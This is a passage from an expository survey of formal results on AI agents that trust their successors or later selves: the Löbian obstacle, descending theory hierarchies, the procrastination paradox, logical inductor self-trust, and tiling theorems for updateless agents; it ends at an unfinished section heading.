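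For any computable learner, the language of arithmetic can express "from some day on, the learner's credence in φ stays above ½". If the learner's credences converged to 1 on every true sentence of arithmetic and to 0 on every false one, this formula would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

A less ambitious designer might require only that the learner come to believe the simplest true generalisations, those, like "PA is consistent", in which a computer can check each instance. Even this requirement has a drawback, which Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable process whose credences converge to 1 on every true claim of this kind, and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, will give arbitrarily low limiting credences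 to some true claims of the form "for every n there is an m".

A short proof uses the sentence ζ. Let ζ now refer to the credences of such a process, and suppose their limits are coherent.

1. Suppose that ζ is false. Then for some k, the credence in ζ never falls below 1/k after day k.
2. That is a true generalisation, and a computer can check each instance by running the process. So its limiting credence is 1.
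3. It contradicts ζ, so the limiting credence in ζ is 0. But by line 1 that limit is at least 1/k, which is impossible.
4. So ζ is true. For every k there is a later day on which the credence in ζ is below 1/k, and since the credences converge, their limit is 0.

In this version the process becomes certain that a true sentence is false. The sentence has the form "for every k there is a day m", which is one step more complex than the generalisations the process gets right.

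The failure is also the counterpart of ω-inconsistency. For each k, running the process long enough proves that the credence in ζ is below 1/k on some later day. So the process becomes certain of every instance of ζ, yet also certain that ζ fails for some k.

A logical inductor avoids this result because it doesn't come to believe every true generalisation of the simplest kind. An inductor over PA becomes certain of exactly the theorems of PA, and PA is ω-consistent, so it never becomes certain of every instance of a law and also certain that the law fails. For an agent that must rely on its own conclusions, permanent doubt about "PA is consistent" seems the better choice, since later evidence can still strengthen a doubtful belief, whereas ordinary conditioning cannot raise a credence of 0.

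Gaifman's condition also conflicts with the principle that any claim one cannot rule out should keep some credence. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that the condition is incompatible with giving positive credence to every sentence that has a model. For example, "PA is inconsistent" has non-standard models, but Gaifman's condition gives it credence 0. The paper also shows that the condition is compatible with a weaker version of the principle. According to *Logical Induction*, however, the Sawin–Demski theorem implies that no computable process can approximate the credences that the 2012 paper constructs.

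*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) accepts the theorem and examines which of its assumptions could be dropped. One option, which goes back to Gaifman and Marc Snir in 1982, is to require definable credences only for simple empirical statements. The paper rejects this option because it gives up credences in arithmetical claims, which were the reason for using such a rich language. It suggests looking at credences over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may be inconsistent. Logical induction already does something similar each day, since some of the truth assignments it uses to judge traders will later turn out to contradict PA. But its limiting credences are coherent, so the theorem still applies to them.

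A logical inductor over PA is consistent in the limit, and the set of sentences whose credences converge to 1 is ω-consistent, but its limiting credences are not countably additive. The limiting credence in a sentence determines the limiting credence in its negation, but the limiting credences in two sentences do not generally determine those in their conjunction or disjunction. Instead of satisfying naive reflection, the learner has beliefs about each day's credences that are accurate to within margins that shrink to 0.

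## Proof-based agents that must approve their successors

A logical inductor can rely on a pattern long before anyone has proved it, but MIRI's earlier work studied agents that require proof. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action achieves its goal, and asked when such an agent could build another like itself. Researchers call this problem "tiling" because the same design has to repeat from one generation to the next.

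An agent that could predict every action of a more intelligent successor would already be as intelligent as that successor, so it cannot check the successor's choices one at a time. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares started from this problem in a 2015 paper on what they call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to reason in general terms, for instance from the fact that the successor has the same goal and checks its plans in a certain way. The usual model of rational choice, in which an agent calculates the expected utility of each option, doesn't capture this reasoning, because the calculation would require the agent to work out what the successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real systems to act only on formal proofs, but they used proofs because they had no better model of general reasoning about a smarter agent.

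### The Löbian obstacle

Let G be the goal, such as "the reactor never overheats", and let T be a sound theory that contains PA and describes the agent's surroundings. The agent performs an action b only if it has proved b → G ("if I do b, then G") in T. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule, uses the same theory and has more time to search for proofs.

1. By reading the child's program, the parent proves that the child does b only if T proves b → G.
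2. To approve the child, the parent has to prove that G holds whatever the child does.
3. To get from 1 to 2, it needs "if T proves b → G, then b → G" for every action b that the child might choose.
4. The parent itself reasons in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves that conditional only for actions b for which it already proves b → G.

The parent can therefore approve the child only if it has already verified every action the child might take, which is the work it was meant to delegate. If T proved the conditional for every b, it would also prove that every action, however reckless, achieves the goal.

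The child is safe, since a sound theory proves b → G only when b → G is true, but the parent can't prove that the child is safe. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also arises when an agent is deciding whether to leave itself running, because its later self is a successor that uses the same theory.

### A chain of three agents

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let PA₁ be PA plus every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ", and define PA₂ from PA₁ in the same way.

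| Agent | Theory | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | PA₂ | those that use PA₁ or PA |
| Parent | PA₁ | those that use PA |
| Child | PA | only those that use something weaker than PA |

The grandparent's approval of the parent also covers the child, because the parent builds the child only if it has a proof in PA₁. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and none can approve an exact copy of itself.

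Adding more levels delays the point where the agent can no longer approve a successor, but doesn't remove it. An agent whose theory combines PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on can approve a successor at any finite level. Once it chooses level 1,000,000, though, at most a million steps down to PA remain. Extending the levels through the infinite ordinals doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

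### Descending without end

One way around this problem is to use an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory assumes that the next is reliable. Visser (1988) studied such sequences in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* and called the theories "thoroughly ungrounded". If agent n uses Tₙ, each agent can approve the next, although no theory assumes its own reliability.

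The obvious definition makes each Tₙ consist of PA plus axioms asserting that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, but these theories are inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "at least one of T₀, T₁, T₂, … is consistent".

1. PA can prove from the definition that every Tₙ contains PA and proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So PA proves that every Tₙ proves C.
2. Now assume C, and let Tₙ be one of the consistent theories. Since Tₙ contains PA and proves C, PA + C must be consistent too.
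3. So PA + C proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes C.
4. T₀ proves C, but it also contains PA and so refutes C. It is therefore inconsistent.

The first step requires PA to prove that the descent goes on forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published a sequence that avoids this by making each endorsement conditional. Let ψ(n) mean "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", where ZFC is the standard theory of sets. Then Tₙ consists of PA and the axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is sound". For any particular n, PA can verify ψ(n) by checking that one number, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent.

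A proof by Jacob Hilton shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a proof of a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ does nothing, and Tₙ proves only what PA does.
2. Tₙ₋₁ then adds the soundness of PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds the soundness of Tₙ₋₁, and so on up to T₀. This is an ordinary finite tower, so T₀ is consistent.
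3. ZFC can carry out this reasoning. So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
4. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify that, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

The theories are consistent because PA can't disprove that the descent stops at some distant level. The descent actually never stops, and the theories prove false statements about it.

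### The procrastination paradox

Suppose there are infinitely many days, with one agent for each, and a button that has to be pressed on some day, no matter which. Agent n uses Tₙ from the conditional sequence and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it. For simplicity, assume that each agent can always tell whether such a proof exists. The rule looks sensible because pressing the button today gains nothing if someone will press it later.

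1. By the rule, Tₙ proves that either agent n + 1 presses the button or Tₙ₊₁ proves that someone after agent n + 1 will.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. So in the second case, someone after agent n + 1 really will press it.
3. In both cases someone after agent n presses the button, and Tₙ has now proved this.
4. So agent n leaves the button alone. The same is true of every agent, so nobody ever presses it.

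Tₙ is wrong and also ω-inconsistent. For each k, PA can check the proof that agent k relies on, and so can prove that agent k does not press the button. Tₙ therefore proves each of these statements, but it also proves that some agent does press the button. In a model of Tₙ, an agent presses it on a day with a non-standard number.

In FS, the exception at a non-standard number involved "sentences" of infinite length and was arguably harmless. Here the exception is an action that someone was supposed to take, and a non-standard day never arrives. No observation will correct the mistake, because after a million idle days the next agent can still prove that a later one will press the button. The agents also lose if an unforeseen shutdown ends the chain on day 5,000, because they will have put off the task every day until then.

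The paradox comes from trusting a successor's proofs that something will happen *eventually*, with no date given. A chain of agents with sound theories could not delay forever. If any of them left the button alone, it would have proved that someone later presses it, and this would be true. So no computable sequence of sound theories can give each agent this kind of trust in the next. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) shows that a computer can list an endless descending sequence of theories in which each proves the next correct only about claims of the form "some number passes this check", and all are correct about such claims. No such sequence exists for claims of the form "there is an n such that every m passes". The claim that someone eventually presses the button has the second form because it means that on some day every candidate proof fails, so that day's agent presses the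 button.

The paradox also arises for agents that don't rely on proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes agents that consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1. Let Bᵢ be the claim that agent i or a later agent presses the button, and suppose the oracle gives Bᵢ a probability below 1. Bᵢ₊₁ implies Bᵢ, so its probability is also below 1. Agent i must then press the button, which gives Bᵢ probability 1 and contradicts the supposition. The oracle must therefore give every Bᵢ probability 1. But these probabilities support one another, as the truth-teller supports itself, and they are compatible with nobody ever pressing the button. Christiano's reflective probability fails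 in a similar way.

One commenter on that post found it hard to take seriously a paradox about agents who forever leave a task to their successors. If the agents know which day is the last, the agent on that day has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button. If a later press is worth less, the agents have a reason not to delay. Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to goals on which sufficiently late actions have little effect. This is reasonable for many tasks, but it excludes some goals that people care about. Someone asked in another comment whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a finite time and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. For anyone who thinks it couldn't, discounting the distant future changes the goal.

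### Trusting only guarantees

A weaker kind of trust avoids the paradox and can still pass down an endless chain. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* presents a construction developed with Christiano, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It replaces "sound" with "consistent", so that Tₙ is PA with the axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The same kind of proof shows that all these theories are consistent. Their added axioms are therefore true, so the theories are sound.

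Consistency is enough to justify trusting Tₙ₊₁ on claims of the form "every number passes this check". If Tₙ₊₁ proved such a claim and some number failed, PA could prove the failure, so Tₙ₊₁ would prove both the claim and its negation. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it also proves that every claim of this form that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". A bounded computation can check whether the world has survived until a given time, at least if the world is computable. "The world is never destroyed" then has the form "every number passes", and so does b → G if a bounded computation can also check whether the child does b. Agents with this goal can keep approving successors forever. The same guarantee holds for "someone will press the button by day 100" but not for "someone will press the button eventually", so a designer who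 wants this kind of chain to finish a task has to set a deadline.

The theories still weaken from one generation to the next, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ itself cannot prove. Fallenstein points out that the loss is limited. Logicians measure a theory's strength by assigning it an ordinal, and a sequence of ordinals that never increases can decrease only finitely many times, so from some generation on, all the theories have the same ordinal.

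The construction is artificial, since a search for contradictions in set theory has nothing to do with the agents' task. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, observe that every known endless descent of sound theories relies on some such device, whereas the theories mathematicians use seem to form an order in which every descent ends. They also show that no device can work for some stronger kinds of trust. Some theories in second-order arithmetic are right about every claim they prove of the form "for every set of numbers, …". There is no endless sequence of such theories in which each proves that the next is right about these claims, even if no computer can list the sequence.

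### Visser's theorem

Albert Visser found the corresponding result for truth before any of this work on agents, and Leitgeb later used it to derive the ω-inconsistency of FS. Tarski's hierarchy has a lowest language with no truth predicate. Visser instead considered predicates Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on, where each Trₙ applies only to sentences whose own truth predicates have numbers above n. Each level therefore depends on further levels, without end. For each n, the theory has the T-schema Trₙ⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for all sentences φ that Trₙ covers.

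Visser proved that this theory is ω-inconsistent. Let yₙ be the sentence "for every m > n, Trₘ does not hold of yₘ".

1. Suppose that yₙ holds. Then yₙ₊₁ is not true.
2. But yₙ also implies that no yₘ with m above n + 1 is true, which is exactly what yₙ₊₁ states. So by the T-schema yₙ₊₁ is true, contradicting line 1.
3. So yₙ fails, and by the T-schema it is not true. The theory proves this for each n separately.
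4. Since y₀ fails, some yₘ with m above 0 is true. But line 3 rules out y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on.

The theory is consistent, because any proof uses the T-schema for only finitely many levels, and one of these is the last. If we drop the level numbers, the argument becomes Yablo's paradox. According to *Enayat Theories* (2019), Visser and Yablo found their versions independently, and Visser's was in a preprint by 1985. The button argument has nearly the same structure. The sentence yₙ holds if no later sentence is true, and agent n presses the button if it has no proof that a later agent will.

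Visser's theory states the T-schema one level at a time. In *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction*, Enayat and Pakhomov (2018) consider a theory that states it for all levels at once and adds that there is no last level. They prove this theory inconsistent using Gödel's second theorem instead of Yablo's paradox. They treat "true at every level" as if it meant "provable" and, as in Stern's proof about FS, show that it satisfies Löb's three conditions. The first condition, that every theorem is true at every level, depends on there being no last level, which ensures that the theory's axioms still hold if we consider only the levels beyond a given one.

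The theory also proves that 0 = 1 is not true at every level. In effect it proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Walsh's result about theories that prove one another's consistency inspired this argument, so the parallel between truth and trust in a successor is more than a resemblance.

| What each level endorses in the next | Stated for all levels at once | Available one level at a time |
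|---|---|---|
| The truth of its sentences | inconsistent | consistent but ω-inconsistent |
| The soundness of its proofs | inconsistent | consistent but ω-inconsistent |
| The consistency of its proofs | inconsistent | can hold of the ordinary numbers |

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies the ψ(n) device directly to truth by making the T-schema at level n conditional on ψ(n). A commenter adapts Hilton's argument to show that a slightly modified version is consistent, but Yablo's sentences show that it is still unsound.

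The parallel ends with the last row of the table. A truth predicate has to be right about every sentence at its level, whereas an agent can limit its trust to certain kinds of theorems. This is why Fallenstein's sequence can be sound even though Visser's can't have a standard model. Visser's argument also requires an endless descent through the levels that the theory can describe. If every such descent is too complicated to define, the hierarchy can have a standard model. That exception is of little use to a designer, because when each program writes its successor, a computer can follow the resulting sequence.

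### Is proof of soundness too much to ask?

Some have argued that the Löbian obstacle rests on a mistaken idea of trust. An agent that acts on its proofs already assumes that what it proves is true of the world, even though it cannot prove this assumption. It could make the same assumption about proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic, including its successor. On this view, Löb's theorem only limits what the logic can prove about itself, and a definition of trust is wrong if it implies that an agent can't trust itself.

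This is right about finished proofs. A parent that receives a proof from its child can check every line and then use the conclusion. But the parent has to decide whether to let the child act on proofs that nobody has found yet. If the assumption that T is sound helps it decide, the parent is reasoning in a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". It can then approve a child that uses only T, but not a copy of itself that makes the same assumption, as in the chain of three agents. If the assumption does not help it decide, the parent refuses to approve the child, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent does.

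In the original example, the parent cannot approve the child even though it can already verify from the child's program that the child acts only on proofs. The argument leaves open how to design an agent that does delegate, even if a defender replies that whether the child's proofs are good is a separate problem from whether the child will act on them as promised. Its suggestion that the parent demands more than it needs is still worth pursuing, and a recent result shows one way to demand less.

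### Payor's tiling result

In *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025), Payor gets an agent to approve itself by changing what the agent has to prove. In his example, someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The designer wants the program to be *good*, meaning that every program in every finite chain of successors starting with it accepts the chocolate. A program is then good exactly when it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

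The first design accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it would need T to prove:

for every Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good.

Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. T proves that Y is not good, so for the agent to approve its own copy, T would have to prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, the agent rejects its own copy.

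Payor's change is to the definition of "good". Call X *good\** if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good\*. The definition mentions itself only inside "provably", so the diagonal lemma supplies it, and by Löb's theorem all the ways of filling it in are provably equivalent. The new design accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good\*. To accept its own copy, it now needs T to prove:

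for every Y, if T proves that Y is good\*, then T proves that Y is good\*.

This is trivial, so the program accepts its copy. It also accepts the first design and every successor that the first design would accept.

The new program has proved less about its descendants. It has proved that each successor it accepts will come with a proof, but it can't conclude that the proof is correct. We can draw that conclusion from outside if T is sound. The first successor is provably good\*, so it is good\*, which means that it accepts the chocolate and that its own successors are provably good\*. The same reasoning then applies to each later generation. The agent can't prove that T is sound, so the designer has to assume it.

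This last argument works because a chain that goes wrong does so at some finite step. The same change would not help with the button. Suppose we call an agent good\* if it presses the button or its successor is provably good\*, and each agent presses the button unless its successor is provably good\*. T then proves that every agent is good\*, so no agent presses the button, even though T is sound. Like Fallenstein's sequence, Payor's method suits goals that forbid something at every step, but it cannot guarantee that a task ever gets done.

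*Working through a small tiling result* describes the method as brittle and credits the idea to someone who had posted it 13 years earlier. The program still rejects a successor with a slightly weaker criterion, which accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is good\*. Such a successor would be safe if T is sound, but the program could approve it only if T proved that whatever T proves to be provable is provable. For a Y that refuses the chocolate, this requirement again conflicts with Löb's theorem.

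Payor suspects that the obstacle comes from using a proof of one fixed length to justify trust in future proofs of every length. He wants a theory that tracks proof lengths, so that agents get this trust without a specially designed definition. Fallenstein's earlier proposal, parametric polymorphism, already uses the fact that parent and child act at different times, but it only partly solves the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski writes that he knows of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who still works on it, and that the results are a long way from giving practical advice.

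Fallenstein's descending theories are consistent and ω-consistent, and so is the theory behind Payor's agent if that theory is sound. An infinite descending sequence of theories, each proving the full soundness of the next, is inconsistent in its obvious form. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's conditional version is consistent but ω-inconsistent. Provability is not compositional for "not" or "or", because a theory can leave a sentence undecided. In place of naive reflection, Fallenstein's agents have factivity for some of their successors' theorems, and Payor's agent is assured only that its successors will come with proofs.

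## When one learner should trust its later self or another learner

An agent that relies on credences instead of proofs has to decide how far to trust the credences it will have tomorrow. Bas van Fraassen's 1984 principle, known as Reflection, is that today's credence, given tomorrow's, should equal tomorrow's. If c₀ gives the agent's credences today and c₁ its credences tomorrow, then

c₀(φ | c₁(φ) = r) = r.

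It follows that an agent's credence today must equal the expected value of its credence tomorrow. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that its credence in rain at the weekend will be 0.9 tomorrow, and a 0.4 probability that it will be 0.2. Its credence today must then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The rule contradicts RKf when it is an axiom about a single moment. It is well justified across time if the agent is certain that it will receive one of several mutually exclusive reports and revise its credences by conditioning on that report. For example, several of the reports might each raise its credence in rain to 0.9. Its current credence in rain, given that one of those reports will arrive, is an average of 0.9s and is therefore also 0.9.

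The standard counterexample to Reflection is a drug that distorts judgement. Suppose a woman learns that her coffee contained a drug that will make her 99% confident by midnight that she can fly. Reflection requires her to be 99% confident now, which is absurd. Van Fraassen (1995) compared his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his mind.

A bookmaker can still profit from her. He buys a ticket from her now for 1p that pays £1 if she can fly, and at midnight he sells it back to her for 99p. She loses 98p whether or not she can fly. *Distorted Reflection* explains that philosophers use arguments of this kind to defend both Reflection and conditioning, so a counterexample to Reflection also casts doubt on the case for conditioning. In response, Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, since an agent that suspects it will reason badly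 later can still be coherent now. This seems right, because the woman loses money through the drug's effect on her beliefs, and adopting those beliefs early would not help her.

### A logical inductor's trust in its later prices

One can prove that a logical inductor's later self deserves trust. Let f(n) be some day after day n, such as 2n. Suppose that on day n the learner prices shares in φ at 70 cents, but prices a claim that pays whatever φ costs on day f(n) at only 60 cents. A trader sells a share of φ and buys the claim. On day f(n), the trader buys the share back at that day's price, and the claim pays the same amount. The trader keeps 10 cents whatever the later price is. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this without limit, so today's price must approach the expected value of the later price.

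As with introspection, a matching expected value is not enough, and trust also requires a result about particular later prices. One would like to prove that if the learner assumes its later price for φ will exceed p, its credence in φ is at least p. The self-trust theorem replaces "exceeds p" with a graded threshold. Choose a small width δ, and give each possible later price x a weight w(x):

- w(x) is 0 if x is at most p;
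- w(x) is (x − p)/δ if x is between p and p + δ;
- w(x) is 1 if x is above p + δ.

If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, a later price of 0.72 has weight 0.2, and any price from 0.8 up has weight 1. Let E be the learner's expected value on day n, and count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem covers any efficiently generated sequence of sentences φₙ, with x the price of φₙ on day f(n):

E(φₙ × w(x)) ≥ p × E(w(x)) − εₙ, where the errors εₙ shrink to 0.

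Dividing both sides by E(w(x)) gives roughly the desired result. But if the learner comes to think that a later price above p is very unlikely, E(w(x)) also shrinks to 0, and the error may then be larger than everything else in the inequality. So the theorem guarantees little about later opinions that the learner hardly expects to have.

A liar-type sentence shows why the threshold has to be graded. Let ψₙ be equivalent to "the price of ψₙ on day f(n) is below 0.5". The price of ψₙ today and its price on day f(n) are both very close to 0.5. If the later price is at least 0.5, ψₙ is false. A sharp threshold at 0.5 would therefore require the learner to have credence of at least 0.5 in ψₙ on the assumption that the later price is at least 0.5, even though that assumption refutes ψₙ.

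| Threshold for the later price | Expected weight | Expected weight where ψₙ is true | Trust requires at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharp, at 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0 | about 0.25 |
| graded, from 0.5 to 0.501 | near 0 | 0 | near 0 |
| graded, from 0.49 to 0.491 | near 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.49 |

The sharp version fails, but both graded versions hold. In the second row, the later price is so close to 0.5 that it receives almost no weight even when it is higher. The learner can therefore trust its later price for ψₙ as an approximation while knowing that it will be on the wrong side of 0.5.

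A similar theorem covers any quantity between 0 and 1 that is definable in arithmetic, such as a plan's payoff in dollars. Roughly, if the learner assumes that it will later expect the plan to pay more than 70 cents, then under that assumption it already expects the plan to pay at least 70 cents.

These results don't contradict the drug example, because they concern the prices that the learner's own program will output. If someone alters the program or the hardware fails, the prices that appear on day f(n) come from a different process. The theorems assume that nothing like the drug interferes, so an agent that can be tampered with needs a separate reason to think that no one has tampered with it.

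### Trust as letting someone else decide

Reflection requires an agent to adopt an opinion exactly. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker standard. You trust an expert if, for any decision, you would rather have the choice made using the expert's credences than your own. The expert may be another person, a body of evidence or your later self.

The reason to look for a principle weaker than Reflection is that nobody can satisfy Reflection towards an expert who may be unsure of their own credences. If you assume that an unsure expert has a particular set of credences, you are certain that they have it. The expert is not certain, so the two of you disagree about at least what the expert's credences are. A logical inductor's later self is this kind of expert, because it knows its own prices only to within a margin.

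One popular fix is to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning what their own credences are. An example with two forecasters shows that this is too weak. In it, your credence in rain is 0.5. You must bet £1 at even odds on rain or no rain, and you may let a forecaster choose for you.

| | Good forecaster | Bad forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain if it will rain | 0.9 | 0.2 |
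| Credence in rain if it will stay dry | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Credence in rain that you expect the forecaster to have | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Your expected result if the forecaster chooses | +£1 | −£1 |

Choosing for yourself has an expected result of 0, so you should let the good forecaster decide. But you would not adopt her credence as your own. If you learned that it was 0.9, you could infer that it will rain, and your credence would rise to 1. She is too cautious. Even when it is going to rain, she would refuse a bet that wins £1 if it rains and loses £10 if it stays dry. You would refuse that bet without her too, so letting her decide loses you nothing. Her credence is closer to the truth than yours whether or not it rains.

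The bad forecaster always chooses the losing bet, but she passes the repaired test because if she learned that her credence in rain was 0.2, she could infer that it will rain, just as you could. Your credence also equals the credence you expect her to have, which isn't true of the good forecaster. So the result that a logical inductor's price approaches its expected later price would not by itself rule out a later self that was always wrong.

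Dorst and colleagues prove that you want the expert to decide exactly when you meet a condition they call total trust. It requires that, for every quantity X and number t, if you assume the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate is also at least t. To see why total trust is necessary, suppose it fails for a plan that pays X. Then, assuming the expert's estimate is at least t, you expect the plan to pay less than t. If the expert can choose between the plan and a sure payment just below t, they take the plan whenever their estimate is at least t, and in those cases you would prefer the sure payment.

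Trusting the expert about the probability of each sentence is not enough to justify leaving decisions to it. An example found by computer has three possible situations, to which you give credences 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. You trust the expert's probabilities, including conditional ones, for everything that can be said about these situations. But the expert would always accept a gamble that pays 29, −3 and −13 in the three situations, even though you expect to lose 0.26 on it. The self-trust theorem for sentences would therefore not justify leaving decisions to a later self. The version for quantities comes closer, because it is total trust with a graded threshold and a shrinking error. The graded threshold is still necessary, since total trust in its exact form fails for ψₙ.

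If you don't trust your later self enough to let it decide for you, a bookmaker can offer you one choice now and another later that together guarantee a loss, even though you are free to refuse every bet. No such pair of choices exists if you would let your later self decide, provided that the later terms do not depend on what you believe then. The bookmaker can profit from the woman who drank the coffee because she should not let her later self decide.

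People usually trust an expert only on certain questions. They might trust a forecaster about the weather, for example, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. When trust is limited in this way, letting an expert decide is a weaker form of trust than matching the expert's credences, even if the expert knows exactly what they themselves believe.

### A tiling theorem for expected utility

An agent that trusts its later decisions has no reason to rewrite the program that will make them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) turns this idea into a tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

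Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent judges each choice by the credences it had before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 after heads, and after tails it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A UDT agent that sees heads pays, even though refusing would save it $10, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. It therefore has no reason to rewrite itself before the toss, unlike an agent that would refuse.

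One version of UDT chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It tiles almost trivially if the environment rewards only outward behaviour, because any policy that includes self-modification is worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without it. But this agent makes only one decision, so it has no later ones to trust. The more interesting version chooses each response separately, without knowing what the others will be.

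Suppose that this agent has made observation o and is considering an action m, which edits its program so that it will do k if it ever observes o′. Let m° be the same outward behaviour without the edit. The proof compares m with the best action that edits nothing:

1. Doing m is worth exactly as much as doing m° would be if the agent were going to do k at o′ anyway. This step uses *fine-grained fairness*, which means that the environment doesn't reward or punish the editing itself. It also uses *limited self-modification*, which allows each edit to change only one other response and forbids it to install further edits.
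2. That is worth no more than the best pair of responses to o and o′ in which the response to o edits nothing. This is true by the definition of "best".
3. Now let the agent assume only that at o′ it will do "whatever belongs to the best pair", without knowing which action that is. *Faith in joint argmax* is the assumption that it still expects at least the value of the best pair from its best non-editing action at o.
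4. By *action coordination*, the agent is certain that whatever belongs to the best pair is also whatever looks best at o′ alone.
5. By *knowledge of decision procedure*, it is certain that at o′ it will do whatever looks best there. The assumption in step 3 therefore adds nothing to what it already believes, and can be dropped.

So m is worth no more than the best action that edits nothing. The agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

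An agent can fail to coordinate its own actions even in simple cases. Suppose it presses a red or a green button on each of two occasions that it can tell apart. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% confident that it will press red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green only $1. But if it presses green and also edits its program to press green on the other occasion, it gets $10. So the agent wants to modify itself, and it is right to want this.

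The proof relies on logical omniscience, meaning certainty about every logical and mathematical truth, although this is not on the list of assumptions. The follow-up note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* finds it in four places: fairness in step 1, and the assumptions in steps 3, 4 and 5. For example, an agent with limited computing power might give different values to the two sides of step 1 because it had not noticed that they are equal.

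Step 3 is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They concede that this almost defeats the purpose, which was to trust a later decision without being able to predict it. There is also a tension with logical omniscience, because an omniscient agent that knew its own program would already know what it would do at o′.

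The proof also takes expectations of expectations, so the agent needs credences about its own credences. The paper suggests Christiano's uncomputable framework for this, and calls its own theorems mathematical sketches. They show that an agent that meets all five assumptions has no incentive to rewrite itself, but not that a computer could run such an agent. They also don't show that the agent's goals are good, since the agent judges every edit by its own utility function and original credences.

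### Removing omniscience

The follow-up note begins with a modest improvement. If the inequality in step 3 holds only to within an error ε, the rest of the proof still works, because the error affects no other step, and the agent's preference for editing itself is at most ε. The note then argues that the errors in all four places tend to 0 on average for an agent that learns from repeated decisions.

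That second result assumes certain links between the agent's beliefs that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help. It also requires that the agent's responses to the two observations be independent, that the agent settle for a weaker kind of optimality, or that it explore its options systematically. And an average can hide rare mistakes. If the agent wrongly prefers to edit itself on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the proportion of bad days tends to 0, but one bad day is enough for an irreversible edit. For self-modification, one would want a bound on each day's error.

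Demski and colleagues would rather prove a tiling theorem for logical inductors, but they describe two obstacles. UDT relies on the agent's earliest credences, and a logical inductor's earliest prices are nearly arbitrary because it has done little computation by then. The agent would also have to act as if it had learned from its later calculations whenever that helps.

The other obstacle is the size of the learner's price lists. If thinking counts as a kind of observation, the agent must consider every list of prices it might come to have. A sentence that spells out the whole list for some day is far longer than any sentence the learner prices on that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences, under which each day's change of prices amounts to conditioning on the new list. But these rules are too permissive, because an agent can satisfy them by being certain that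 tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Such an agent would assign probability 0 to every change that actually occurs. The paper conjectures that further rules of this kind will be enough for a tiling theorem, but does not prove it.

### One learner for people and one for AI

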